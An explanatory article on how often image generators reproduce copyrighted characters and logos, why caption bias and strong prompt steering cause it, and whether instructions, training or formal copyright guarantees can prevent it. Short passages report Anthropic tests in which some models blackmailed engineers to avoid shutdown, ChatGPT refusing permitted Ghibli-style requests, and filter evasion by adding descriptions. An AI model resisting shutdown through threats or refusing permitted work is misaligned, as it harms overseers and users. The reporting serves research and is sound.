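| PixArt-Sigma (open) | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| FLUX.1-dev (open) | 0% | 34% | 34% |
| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | 31% | 19% | 28% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 11% | 18% | 20% |
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 50% | 17% | 34% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37% | 14% | 22% |

Titan's rate was 17%, compared with 34% for FLUX.1-dev, which refused nothing. Titan's lower rate seems to come mainly from refusing prompts, because when it accepted one, it produced recognisable protected material about as often as FLUX.1-dev did. The comparison isn't exact, though, because Titan refused very few prompts for logos, so logos made up a larger share of the pictures it returned.

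DALL·E 3 produced recognisable material almost as rarely as Titan while refusing far fewer prompts. This may be partly because OpenAI rewrites prompts for DALL·E 3, or the model may be worse at likenesses. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 refused more prompts than DALL·E 3 and still produced recognisable material more than twice as often.

Direct prompts produced recognisable material about 50% of the time on average, compared with 27% to 28% for indirect prompts. The generators refused only 7% to 8% of the indirect prompts. Titan, Nova Canvas and Gen-4 Image refused about 80% of the direct prompts, and most of the ones they accepted were for logos. Adding a long description to the name, a known way of getting past filters, made little difference.

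### Logos, faces and fame

The same three generators refused no more than 2% of the prompts for logos, compared with roughly 30% to 70% in the other categories. DALL·E 3 refused logos more than anything else, at 24%. Developers rarely explain such choices. Blocking brand names is difficult because many are ordinary words, and a generator that blocked "Apple" would also block requests for pictures of the fruit. Logos also belong in many innocent pictures, such as street scenes. A user may overlook a logo on a shop sign or a wrench more easily than a character like Mario.

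Prompts for superheroes and villains had the highest average refusal rate. Even so, indirect prompts for these characters, written as 60-word descriptions or keyword lists, produced recognisable material 47% to 48% of the time. For the same kinds of prompt, the rate was about 27% for cartoon characters, 28% for video game characters and 31% to 34% for logos.

The rate for celebrities was only 7% to 8%. Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions of celebrities were often vague. One described Daniel Craig as a tall, lean actor with short dark hair, blue eyes, a strong jaw and some stubble, which fits many men. Developers may also have removed celebrities from the training data or altered faces before returning the pictures.

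More famous subjects appeared about 1.7 times as often as less famous ones, although the generators refused them only 1.2 times as often. This would be expected if models learn best what appears most often in their training data. But the detector also recognises famous characters more easily, so it may have missed some minor manga heroes that a generator drew accurately. A language model also chose the less famous subjects, so they can't be very obscure.

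### Why the indirect prompts don't measure innocent use

Hoag and colleagues use indirect prompts to represent both users who have no protected subject in mind and users trying to get round a filter. But a language model wrote those prompts by describing a particular subject. The keywords for Wonder Woman included a golden lasso, a tiara, a star emblem and Amazonian armour. Anyone who typed those would probably want her, or at least not be surprised to see her. One prompt for Apple's logo described a stylised fruit with a bite taken out of it and mentioned a technology company based in California. An illustrator given that brief might well draw Apple's logo too.

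A games studio that wants a new heroine might type only "warrior princess with a shield" into a generator. It would presumably get Wonder Woman much less than 47% of the time, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much less. To find out, researchers would need to take a sample of real requests that neither name nor closely describe anyone, and count the protected characters that appear anyway. Midjourney's records could supply this data if the parties to the Disney case include such prompts in their sample.

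Some features of the test could instead have made the rates too low. The language model made mistakes, such as putting the bite on the left of Apple's logo rather than the right and giving Wonder Woman golden hair. The prompts also often mentioned an occupation or a franchise, which may have triggered the safeguards and led to more refusals.

All the researchers work for Sony AI or its parent company, Sony Group, which owns films, music and games. The list of characters includes Aloy, the heroine of a PlayStation series. Sony therefore has an interest in showing that generators copy. But the researchers published their prompt templates and the detector's mediocre scores, and they warn readers not to treat the results as an assessment of legal risk.

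The results are also nine months old. The fourteen generators don't include ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, and there seems to be no comparable test of the systems released since March.

### How far the detector can be trusted

To choose a detector, Hoag and colleagues tried 14 models on 14,809 pictures that people had labelled. Of these, 6,885 showed the subject in question and 7,924 did not. The best detector had an accuracy of 67.7%, meaning that it was right about 67.7% of the pictures. Its F1 score, which balances missed subjects against false alarms, was 71.3%:

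F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

These two scores are enough to work out how often the detector made each kind of mistake. An accuracy of 67.7% means that it was wrong about 32.3% of the pictures, or about 4,783. Misses and false alarms must add up to that number, so:

0.713 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + 4,783)

The detector therefore found about 5,942, or 86%, of the 6,885 pictures that showed the subject and missed the other 943. The remaining 3,840 mistakes were false alarms, about 48% of the 7,924 pictures without the subject.

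If those error rates also held for the generated pictures, there would be a standard way to correct the results:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For FLUX.1-dev, which refused nothing, this gives (34 − 48) / (86 − 48), or about −37%, which is impossible for a rate. A detector that raised false alarms on 48% of harmless pictures would have flagged at least about 48% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures, even if all of them were harmless, but it flagged 34%. For the 30-word descriptions of celebrities, it flagged only 1%, so false alarms must have been very rare there.

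The labels probably explain much of the discrepancy. People recorded whether a picture showed one specific subject, while the detector checked for any protected subject. If a web search for Superman returned a picture of Batman, the label would be "no" and the detector's correct "yes" would count as a false alarm. The test collection would contain many such pictures, because the team gathered its images by searching for protected subjects or asking a model to draw them.

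The headline rates could therefore be too high or too low, and the published scores can't show which. To find out, people would have to check a sample of the generated pictures, as He and colleagues did on a small scale for CopyCat. The researchers could also count only pictures where the detector names the subject described in the prompt. When the detector correctly flagged a picture with one protected subject, it gave the right name 89.6% of the time.

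Comparisons between generators are safer, since the same detector was used on all of them. The gap between Nova Canvas at 14% and Imagen 4 at 49% is unlikely to result from detector error, but a difference of two or three points may mean nothing.

### Early searches for copied pictures

Early studies looked only for copies of particular training pictures. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) counted a generated picture as copied if it contained an object that appeared identically in a training picture, ignoring minor variations. Models they trained on 300 or 3,000 faces from a celebrity collection reproduced some of them outright. When they used the whole collection, the closest matches were very similar but not the same. They detected no copying in a model trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs.

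Stable Diffusion clearly copied from its training pictures even though its collection was much bigger, so a large collection doesn't by itself prevent copying. Somepalli and colleagues probably underestimated how often it did so, because they searched for matches among only 12 million of its roughly two billion training pictures, or about 0.6%.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues tested the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, which they thought the model was most likely to copy. They used each picture's caption as a prompt and generated 500 images from it, 175 million in total. Each image started from different random noise, so the results should have varied. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected that the model had memorised a picture.

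Researchers extracted 109 near-copies of training pictures from Stable Diffusion, about one for every 3,200 pictures they targeted. Most of the originals appeared at least 100 times in the training data, and 58% of the copied pictures were photographs of a recognisable person. When the researchers instead targeted the 10,000 pictures with the most unusual captions, they extracted none. The same approach extracted three of 500 pictures from Google's Imagen, so repetition may not be the only cause of memorisation.

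Image generators usually don't memorise a picture even when it is heavily repeated in their training data. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found almost a third of Stable Diffusion's two billion training pictures were near-duplicates. If the model had memorised most of those, Nasr and colleagues would have found far more than 109. The paper also reports extracting pictures from Midjourney, so the problem isn't confined to Stable Diffusion.

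These small numbers are reassuring for photographers, but they are a poor guide to how often generators reproduce characters, because Nasr and colleagues counted an image as a copy only if it closely matched a single training picture. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced an entirely recognisable one that didn't meet this definition. A perfect drawing of Mario in a new pose wouldn't have met it either.

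### The Snoopy problem

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory, calls this gap between copying a picture and copying a character the "Snoopy problem". He argues that the more abstractly copyright protects a work, the more likely a model is to copy it. Copyright in Snoopy, for example, also covers new drawings of him.

Sag tried to make Stable Diffusion and Midjourney reproduce a Salvador Dalí painting, and got pictures that were obviously in Dalí's style but didn't look much like the painting. Stable Diffusion also failed to recreate a photograph of orange macarons from its training data, even when he used the original caption. But both generators readily drew Snoopy lying on a red doghouse and Mickey Mouse winking.

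A model that trains on a thousand different pictures captioned "Snoopy" learns what they have in common, such as the white body, black ears and big nose. Courts look for much the same shared features when they decide whether copyright protects a character, as in the Batmobile case, so training tends to pick out the features that make a character protectable.

The problem extends beyond characters. Midjourney produced close imitations of Banksy's girl with a balloon when Sag described a black-and-white stencil of a little girl reaching for a heart-shaped red balloon, without mentioning Banksy. The picture is simple, like Snoopy, and appears often with small variations and similar captions.

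Developers often delete duplicates from the training data to reduce memorisation. This should help with a stock photograph that appears on hundreds of websites, but it would do much less to stop a generator from reproducing Snoopy. A thousand different drawings of him aren't duplicates, so they would all stay in the data.

### Words that lead to one character

Snoopy appeared because Sag's prompt named him. The prompt "videogame, plumber" doesn't name Mario, but it produces him because of the captions in the training data. If most pictures with those words in their captions show Mario, a model learns that video game plumbers look like him, because there are too few other examples for it to learn that they can look like anything.

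Luxi He and colleagues found support for this when they compared the words that appear most often with a character's name in different collections of text. Prompts made of words from LAION's image captions generally produced more characters than prompts made of words from ordinary web text, presumably because image models learn from captions.

The same words also helped explain why rewriting a prompt sometimes failed. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained an average of 0.67 of its top five caption words, compared with 0.39 for those that didn't.

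### Why the most typical picture wins

A generator asked for a "video game plumber" may draw Mario almost every time, even if only 75% of the pictures with that caption showed him. This can happen because of w, the setting for how strongly the prompt steers the picture. A high w favours whatever most distinguishes pictures with that caption from pictures in general.

In an idealised version, the odds that the picture shows Mario rather than another plumber are:

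odds = (pictures of Mario / pictures of other plumbers) × (how much more often the words accompany Mario)^w

Suppose the training data contains as many pictures of Mario as of other plumbers, but the words "video game plumber" are three times as common in Mario's captions as in the others. With w at 1, the odds of getting Mario are 3 to 1, or 75%. With w at 3, they are 27 to 1, or about 96%. At 7.5, the setting Hoag and colleagues used for the three open models, they are nearly 3,800 to 1.

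Real generators follow this formula only roughly, but it shows how a modest bias in the captions can become a near-certainty in the pictures. Developers accept this because a higher w makes pictures match their prompts more closely. A lower w would produce more varied plumbers, but also more pictures that leave out part of the request.

Strong steering may also bring out characters that a model has barely learned. Alkhatib and colleagues set the steering strength, w, to 15 and 20 when they got Spider-Man from a model trained only on Creative Commons photographs, and to 10 for Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader. They don't show what the same prompts produced at lower settings, so the characters might have appeared anyway.

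### The archaeologist with a bullwhip

On 3 April 2025, Hubschmann published a post in the newsletter *The AI Underwriter* whose title was a prompt, "An image of an archeologist adventurer who wears a hat and uses a bullwhip". ChatGPT had responded to the prompt with an image of Indiana Jones. MgB2, a Hacker News reader, described the image as more or less a copy of a publicity photograph, including Harrison Ford's face. The prompt didn't mention Ford or specify the archaeologist's sex, ethnicity, period or style of hat.

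Another reader replied that in a game of charades almost anyone would guess Indiana Jones from those clues, and that a street artist would probably draw something similar unless told not to. The objection is reasonable because a hat and a bullwhip are much better clues than a plumber's job. But one reader who knew the films well disagreed, having pictured a chubby man with a moustache, glasses and a round explorer's hat.

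Even an illustrator who immediately thought of Indiana Jones wouldn't have to draw Harrison Ford. As another reader pointed out, comics often use characters who are obviously inspired by a famous one but legally distinct. Anyone may use the idea of an adventurous archaeologist with a whip, and illustrating it didn't require Ford's face. ChatGPT's mistake was to fill in every detail the prompt left open with the most famous example.

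A reader called sothatsit thought users could easily avoid this by adding detail to their prompts. When sothatsit asked for an Indian female archaeologist with the same hat and whip, ChatGPT produced an entirely new character. This fits the explanation based on captions. "Indian female" would rarely appear in the caption of a picture of Harrison Ford, so strong steering toward those words would move the image away from him. The trick is useful to someone who has noticed the problem and is happy to change the character, but it wouldn't help a user who wanted a middle-aged white archaeologist, or one who had never seen the films and didn't know whom to avoid.

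## Whether telling or teaching a model to respect creators changes what it draws

A user who has never seen the Indiana Jones films wouldn't know to tell an image generator to avoid drawing Indiana Jones, but could still ask for a character nobody else owns. If that worked, developers could add the request to every prompt so users wouldn't have to think of it. Researchers at the insurance company Munich Re tried a version of this in December 2025. The request worked very well on one image model and made little difference on two others.

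### Asking for an original character

*Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* reuses the 50 characters from the CopyCat study and tests three open models: Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt. The basic prompt was just a request for a picture of the named character. The researchers then added what they call a task instruction, which was to turn the character into an entirely original creation, using "inventive shapes, different colors, and fantastical clothing" to keep it "legally distinct from copyrighted material".

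They also tried a version with steps, which they call chain-of-thought prompting. It told the model to imagine a new interpretation, add a creative twist and finally check that the picture was legally distinct from the original. Chatbots can follow steps like these because they write out their reasoning before they answer. But these three image models take in the whole prompt at once and never compare the finished picture with anything, so the steps could only work as extra description.

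The paper's opening example is Lightning McQueen, the racing car from Pixar's *Cars*. PixArt drew him when the prompt named him, but when the prompt also included the task instruction, it produced a picture that the researchers judged not to infringe. People who knew all 50 characters made these judgements, which are not legal findings. The table shows how many of the 50 they considered infringing.

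| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's name | 34 | 39 | 33 |
| Name, with task instruction | 3 | 36 | 30 |
| Keywords instead of the name | 6 | 19 | 16 |
| Keywords, with task instruction | 2 | 18 | 14 |
| Name, with negative prompt | 6 | 8 | 22 |
| Name, with negative prompt and task instruction | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Keywords, with negative prompt | 2 | 5 | 5 |
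| Keywords, with negative prompt and task instruction | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Lightning McQueen was an unusual success. The instruction reduced the total by only three characters on PixArt and three on Stable Diffusion 3, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that larger models memorise more and are therefore harder to steer with words. Their method of choosing the instruction may also have favoured Stable Diffusion 2. They asked the language model GPT-5 for variants of a draft, compared them on Stable Diffusion 2 and kept the one with the best balance of results.

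The keyword prompts were much like the request from the plumbing firm that wanted a red cap and blue overalls, since Mario's keywords were a red hat, a moustache, blue overalls and white gloves. Adding the task instruction to these prompts lowered Stable Diffusion 3's count from 19 characters to 18 and PixArt's from 16 to 14. The version with steps did slightly better, at 14 and 13. Telling these two models to be original did not help much when the user hadn't named a character.

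The instruction was more useful when combined with a negative prompt containing the character's name. On PixArt, the two together produced 9 characters, compared with 22 for the negative prompt alone. Perhaps the negative prompt pushed the picture away from the character and the instruction gave the model something else to draw. But somebody has to know which character to name, so this result doesn't show a model following a general rule about other people's characters.

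The words about the law also probably didn't have much effect. The researchers suspect that the phrase about shapes, colours and clothing caused most of the change. Spider-Man no longer looked like Spider-Man once his costume changed, whereas Pikachu was still recognisable in new clothes. However, they did not test "legally distinct" on its own. If they are right, the instruction worked because it named changes that happen to disguise some characters. An illustrator told only to draw "nothing that belongs to anyone else" would work out that Spider-Man's costume had to change.

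It is hard to judge how much less useful the instruction makes the pictures to the user. The researchers measured relevance by having another model compare each picture with the character's keywords. The instruction lowered this score by about 10% on Stable Diffusion 2 and by no more than about 5% on the other models. But Batman's keywords include a cowl and a bat symbol, so an original superhero would score lower for leaving out the things that make Batman recognisable. The score also fell most on the model where the instruction worked. The other models went on drawing the same characters, so their scores could hardly have fallen much.

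Some of the pictures illustrate the trade-off. With several safeguards combined, Stable Diffusion 3 replaced Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, with a generic snowman, and Buzz Lightyear with a generic winged astronaut. These would suit someone who wanted any snowman or astronaut, but not someone who wanted those characters. For some characters, negative prompts left only an empty background, which avoided infringement but was useless to the user.

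### Why "not the Simpsons" can produce the Simpsons

The Munich Re instruction mostly described what to draw. People more often say what they don't want, and image models handle such instructions badly. Downes (2024), a Canadian writer on education and technology, tried to get a cartoon in the style of *The Simpsons* without the Simpsons themselves. He used ChatGPT, which passed its requests to DALL·E.

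His first attempt produced the Simpsons. He told ChatGPT not to use Simpsons characters, then listed ways the picture should not resemble them, but they still appeared. He wrote that the system would create "original" characters by "changing their clothes or putting on sunglasses". New clothes don't disguise Bart Simpson, because people recognise him by his head, though they may be enough to disguise Spider-Man.

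Downes thinks that DALL·E assembled its cartoons from parts that were too coarse. If the only heads a model associates with a style are those of Bart, Homer and their family, it can rearrange them endlessly without inventing a new character. His request was also difficult, because he wanted the style without the characters who define it. Yet he includes a cartoon by D'Arcy Norman that has the general look of the series and plainly isn't the Simpsons. The experiment is nearly three years old, and Downes doesn't show the prompts that ChatGPT wrote for DALL·E. ChatGPT may have understood his request and still put the word "Simpsons" in the prompt.

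That word would have been a problem even with "not" in front of it. Hardly anyone captions a photograph of a street "no Simpsons", so the word appears in training data mainly beside pictures of the Simpsons. The model therefore has few examples from which to learn that "not" or "without" changes what should appear.

More recent models still have this weakness. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (November 2026) compares what models draw when asked for, say, a desk without a lamp and a desk with one. The test covers more than 5,000 kinds of object and over 900,000 pictures. Its main score measures how much difference the negation makes, and every open model scored below 0.038.

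Models fail by removing too little, and almost never by misreading the prompt as a request for the opposite. In 8% to 19% of cases, depending on the model, the unwanted thing appeared under both prompts, and in another 9% to 25% the negation only partly suppressed it. In most of the remaining cases, the thing was too faint to judge, so these percentages understate how often negation failed when there was something clear to remove.

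*Negation without Confusion* (2026) made FLUX.1 and several versions of Stable Diffusion better at leaving out what a prompt excluded, such as the cheese on a burger, without fully retraining them. Its method adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt, using additional prompts as a guide. It preserved picture quality, which older suppression methods often reduced.

An image generator can follow a request for a burger without cheese much more easily than a request for a plumber who isn't someone else's character, because the first request names exactly what to leave out. The second rules out thousands of characters without naming any. This problem came up in the CopyCat study, where putting "Copyrighted character" in a negative prompt didn't help.

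### Whether a language model in front helps

A language model could avoid the problem by leaving the negation out of the prompt it writes for the image model. Given "a plumber, but not Mario", it could describe the plumber as a tall woman with grey hair and a green jacket. The image model would then have a full description to match, with no mention of Mario. The user sothatsit did this by hand when asking ChatGPT for an Indian woman with the archaeologist's hat and whip.

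The November benchmark gives a rough idea of whether newer systems manage this. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, which both build on large language models, scored about 0.09. That is more than twice the score of any open model, but still low. The comparison is limited because only 4,290 of the pictures came from these two systems, both companies have released newer systems, and the paper's main example is a lamp, which is nobody's intellectual property.

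Better language skills may also make a generator better at drawing protected characters. In the Sony AI tests, GPT Image 1 produced recognisable protected material more than twice as often as the older DALL·E 3. A system that understands language better will also better understand a description of Wonder Woman. Whether it avoids drawing her depends on what its developer has told or trained it to do.

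Sony AI's researchers did not run their prompts a second time with an instruction to respect other people's characters. That experiment would be easy to run and would show how much the instruction helps with current commercial systems. The Munich Re results can't show this, because none of the three models can reason about a request before drawing, as a chatbot can.

### What OpenAI has written down

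OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition told the assistant to respect creators and their "intellectual property rights" while still trying to help the user (OpenAI, 2025). This was a root-level rule, which neither users nor developers can override, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

The edition gives two examples of the rule. In one, a user asks for a song's lyrics, and the assistant declines but offers to discuss its themes. In the other, the assistant declines to bypass a newspaper's paywall. Both users ask for a specific existing work, and neither wants a picture. The examples don't show how the rule applies to a plumbing firm whose chosen colours happen to be Mario's, or to a parent who wants Mario on a birthday card.

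OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company now puts more weight on what people leave unsaid. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgement in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, as part of care, models should follow "relevant social and professional norms". These seem to include illustrators' norm against giving a client somebody else's character.

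*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new edition which argues that a model can fail people by following instructions only literally, but can also undermine them by privately deciding what they "really" want. A generator is being too literal if it returns Mario for "videogame, plumber", and is guessing too freely if it silently changes the plumbing firm's colours to grey. Mowshowitz reports that when a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the possibilities or ask for clarification. It could send the firm a plumber in its colours who looks nothing like Mario, and explain why it left out the moustache.

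Mowshowitz found the two editions similar in philosophy and practice. The main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. The song lyrics example also does little to explain what "respect" requires, because almost any reading of "respect creators" would forbid printing the whole song.

Rules for particular products can be more specific. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* quotes the system card for GPT-4o's image generator, which says OpenAI added a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist. The company still allowed the styles of whole studios. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT nevertheless sometimes refused requests for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, citing copyright. The generator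 was apparently stricter than OpenAI intended, so a written rule can also fail by being applied too broadly.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders can't easily check whether the models follow the part about creators, because the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports no results on copyright.

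### Instructions and habits

Publishing a document doesn't by itself change what a generator draws. The developer has to include the rule in the instructions the model receives with each request, or train the model to follow it without those instructions. Only the trained behavior would resemble an illustrator's habit of leaving other people's characters out of her work when the client hasn't mentioned them. To test for it, someone would remove the written instructions, turn off the filters, ask for a plumber and check whether the model draws Mario.

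A language model may have a strong tendency to respect creators, while the image model it sends prompts to has a strong tendency to draw Mario whenever a prompt contains "video game plumber". If the language model passes on that phrase, its tendency to respect creators won't change the image. Training the language model would help only if it learned which innocent-looking words to replace.

Most evidence on whether models can learn principles comes from text models. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had earlier tested AI models on fictional ethical dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop such behaviour in older Claude models.

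Training a model on examples of the right behaviour in situations much like the test improved its test scores but not its results on separate audits. Training it to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test put the model itself under threat. Anthropic found that 3 million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as 84 million tokens of situations resembling the test. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

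That result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach a generator why artists don't copy, rather than give it a list of characters to avoid. But not all of the training that Kutasov and colleagues tried carried over. Practice on situations like those in the test did not improve the audit results. A developer would therefore have to check whether a generator taught not to copy also avoids copying in cases that weren't part of its training.

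A language model can learn from an essay about why a client would not want somebody else's character, but an image model trained in the usual way learns only from captioned pictures. Its developer can only give it examples, such as many different plumbers captioned "video game plumber". This is closer to training on the test cases than to teaching a principle, and a model that learned to draw varied plumbers this way might still give every archaeologist Harrison Ford's face. Concept erasure has been similarly narrow, in that a model could still draw red cars after "car" was erased.

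A single network that handles both language and pictures might do better, because what it learned from the essay could in principle affect what it draws. Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor the Munich Re researchers tested this. The experiment would need two copies of the same generator, one of them trained on text that explains the reasons behind artists' norms but doesn't mention Mario or any other character in the test. Both copies would then get ordinary requests with the safeguards off. If the trained copy drew fewer protected characters and still drew the red cap for the plumbing firm, it would have learned something like what illustrators know. OpenAI says it has been exploring new ways to train models on the values in its Spec and will share results later, but it has not said whether these will include pictures.

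## Whether the line between copying and permitted use can be computed

A generator that had learned all of a good illustrator's habits would still need to tell copying the law forbids from copying it allows. Computer scientists have tried to express that difference as a number a program can calculate, such as the similarity between two pictures or the effect of one training picture on a model's output. But whether a picture infringes copyright often depends on facts that aren't in the picture, the prompt or the model.

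### Facts outside the picture

In the United States, the version of Mickey Mouse in the 1928 cartoon *Steamboat Willie* entered the public domain at the start of 2024. His white gloves, which first appeared in 1929, followed a year later. But Disney still owns the copyright in features added in later versions, such as the sorcerer's costume from *Fantasia* (1940). A filter that recognised Mickey perfectly would therefore also have to identify which film each of his features came from.

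A program that computes this line would also need the country as an input. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) note in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that copyright in most countries lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. Ub Iwerks, who animated *Steamboat Willie*, died in 1971, so a country that applied this rule strictly would protect his drawings until the end of 2041. Many countries shorten the term for foreign works whose copyright has ended at home, so a developer would have to check each country's rules.

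A licence can cover one picture but not another that looks much like it. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith allowed an artist to use her portrait of the musician Prince as a reference for a single illustration, but Andy Warhol made 16 works from it. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled in her favour over the licensing of one of the other works to a magazine. It left open whether a museum could lawfully display the same work. Similarly, British law lets a student copy a picture for private study, within limits, but that exception doesn't cover selling prints.

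Parody is harder still because a parody has to resemble its target. In the 2014 *Deckmyn* case, about a political calendar that imitated a Belgian comic book cover, the European Union's highest court said a parody must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it and express humour or mockery. National courts must also strike a fair balance between the parodist's freedom of expression and the owner's interests, which include not being associated with a discriminatory message.

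*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that tries to calculate whether this exception applies. A language model judges each element of the test, and the system combines the judgements into a score. Evocation and difference count most, humour and mockery come next, and fair balance counts least. Language models can probably recognise many jokes, so this could help a lawyer sort through many pictures. But because fair balance counts least, a funny, inventive and racist parody might still score well, and that is the kind the court was worried about. American fair use is also hard to score. Elkin-Koren and colleagues stress that courts weigh the four factors together in each case, so a defendant doesn't win just by getting three of them.

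The law also tolerates more copying of some works than of others. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, distinguish thin protection from thick. A standard product photograph has thin protection, which covers little more than exact duplication, while a well-developed character has thick protection, which extends to new stories and formats. Yin and colleagues' detector reports an infringement whenever the similarity between two pictures passes a set threshold. A threshold low enough to catch Snoopy in a new pose might also flag ordinary pictures of the same vodka bottle that two photographers took independently. The right threshold can also change over time, because a once-original element can become a genre convention and lose protection, while a character can gain protection as its creators develop it.

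### What a filter must get wrong

A filter can't determine how people will use a picture. Suppose 1,000 people request the picture of Yoda drinking coffee, and 700 would use it lawfully while 300 would print it on mugs and sell them. Blocking the picture unfairly denies it to 700 people, while allowing it permits 300 infringements. A better Yoda detector wouldn't help, because Yoda is in the picture in all 1,000 cases. The generator could require users to state their purpose, but a mug seller can lie, and someone who wanted the picture as a private joke may later decide to sell it.

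Over-blocking mostly harms people who had a right to the picture, such as a cartoonist mocking Disney or a teacher discussing how it designs characters. They get no picture and often no explanation, whereas an owner harmed by under-blocking can at least complain to the developer or sue. Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that the public also loses, because copyright law is meant to leave later artists room to build on existing work.

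Developers may have a financial incentive to block too many requests. Suppose each refusal costs a developer 10 cents in lost business, and each infringing picture costs it an average of $1,000 in legal claims. The developer would save money by refusing any request with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of infringing, even if it turned away thousands of lawful requests for every unlawful one. A developer could also have an incentive to block too few requests if famous characters attract enough subscribers, as one lawyer suspected was the case at Midjourney.

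Researchers have started to measure how often image generators refuse harmless requests. *OVERT* (2025) contains 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones. This works when someone can label a prompt as harmless in advance. A request for Yoda drinking coffee can't be labeled that way, because it is harmless if a cartoonist sends it but harmful if a mug seller does.

### Comparing a model with one that never saw the work

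*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposes a mathematical approach called near access-freeness, based on the rule that independent creation isn't copying. It compares the model with a "safe" model trained without the protected work, rather than judging the picture directly. If the model is hardly more likely than the safe one to produce something similar to the work, then having seen the work made little difference.

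For every prompt x and every possible picture y, the model must satisfy:

p(y|x) ≤ 2^k × safe(y|x)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the real model returns picture y for prompt x, and safe(y|x) is the same probability for the safe model. k limits how far the two may differ, and raising k by one doubles that limit. The same limit applies to the total probability of all pictures a court would consider substantially similar to the work.

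A safe model that has never seen the photograph of an otter leaping out of the water might, by luck, produce something substantially similar once in a million attempts. If k is 10, the real model may do so at most 2^10, or 1,024, times as often, which is about once in a thousand attempts. If k is 0, it may do so no more often than the safe model.

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would take far too much computation, so Vyas and colleagues train only two. They split the training pictures into two halves and train one model on each. If the otter photograph appears only once, one of the two models was trained without it and can serve as the safe model for that photograph. The same is true of every other picture that appears once.

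The method then combines the two models by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each possible picture. These add up to less than 100%, so it scales them up to total 100%. The following example simplifies one from the paper. Each model has memorised one photograph from its own half of the training data and returns it half the time.

| Possible result | Model A | Model B | Smaller of the two | After scaling up |
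|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otter photograph, seen only by A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Another photograph, seen only by B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| New pictures | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Both memorised photographs disappear, because each model in effect rules out what only the other has memorised. The new pictures become twice as likely as under either model, so k is 1. The less the two models' outputs overlap, the more the remaining probabilities have to grow. If only about a thousandth of their output overlapped, k could be as high as 10.

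Finding the smaller probability for every possible picture is impractical with a large image model, so Vyas and colleagues also describe a version that generates a picture with an ordinary model and checks it against the two models trained on half the data each. If the ordinary model was more than 2^k times as likely as either of them to produce the picture, the system discards it and tries again.

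They tested this version on a standard collection of 50,000 tiny photographs, plus many copies of two other pictures that stood in for protected works. The ordinary model reproduced both pictures. With the check in place, they found no copies among 2,000 generated images, and the check discarded only about 3.5% of what the ordinary model generated.

They set k to 500 in this experiment, which is a very loose limit, since 2^500 has 151 digits. They estimate that the limit could still rule out exact copies, because a safe model's chance of matching every pixel by luck is far smaller than one in 2^500. But a safe model might draw something merely similar to a protected work once in a million attempts, and multiplying that chance by 2^500 gives a limit far above 100%, which rules nothing out. The check worked well in the experiment, but the estimated guarantee covers only exact copies.

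### When the character is in thousands of pictures

The method needs at least one model trained without the work. Mario appears in thousands of pictures, so both halves of a web collection would contain him. If each model drew him for half of all requests for a video game plumber, the smaller of the two probabilities would still be 50%, and the method would not filter him out. The limit would be 50% even with k at 0. With k at 10 it would be 1,024 times as high, or 51,200%, and a limit above 100% restricts nothing.

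For a work that appears in m pictures, Vyas and colleagues suggest splitting the collection into m + 1 parts, so that at least one part is free of it. For a character in 5,000 pictures, that could mean training 5,001 models, each on a tiny share of the data. They also suggest grouping related pictures, for example by content or author, and keeping each group in one part. Like deleting duplicates, this would work much better for a widely copied stock photograph than for Mario, who appears in many different drawings and as toys and costumes.

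The mathematics is therefore most useful to people who get the least protection from filters, such as a photographer whose picture circulates without a credit. It adds little for Nintendo, because a filter can recognise its character from the character's appearance.

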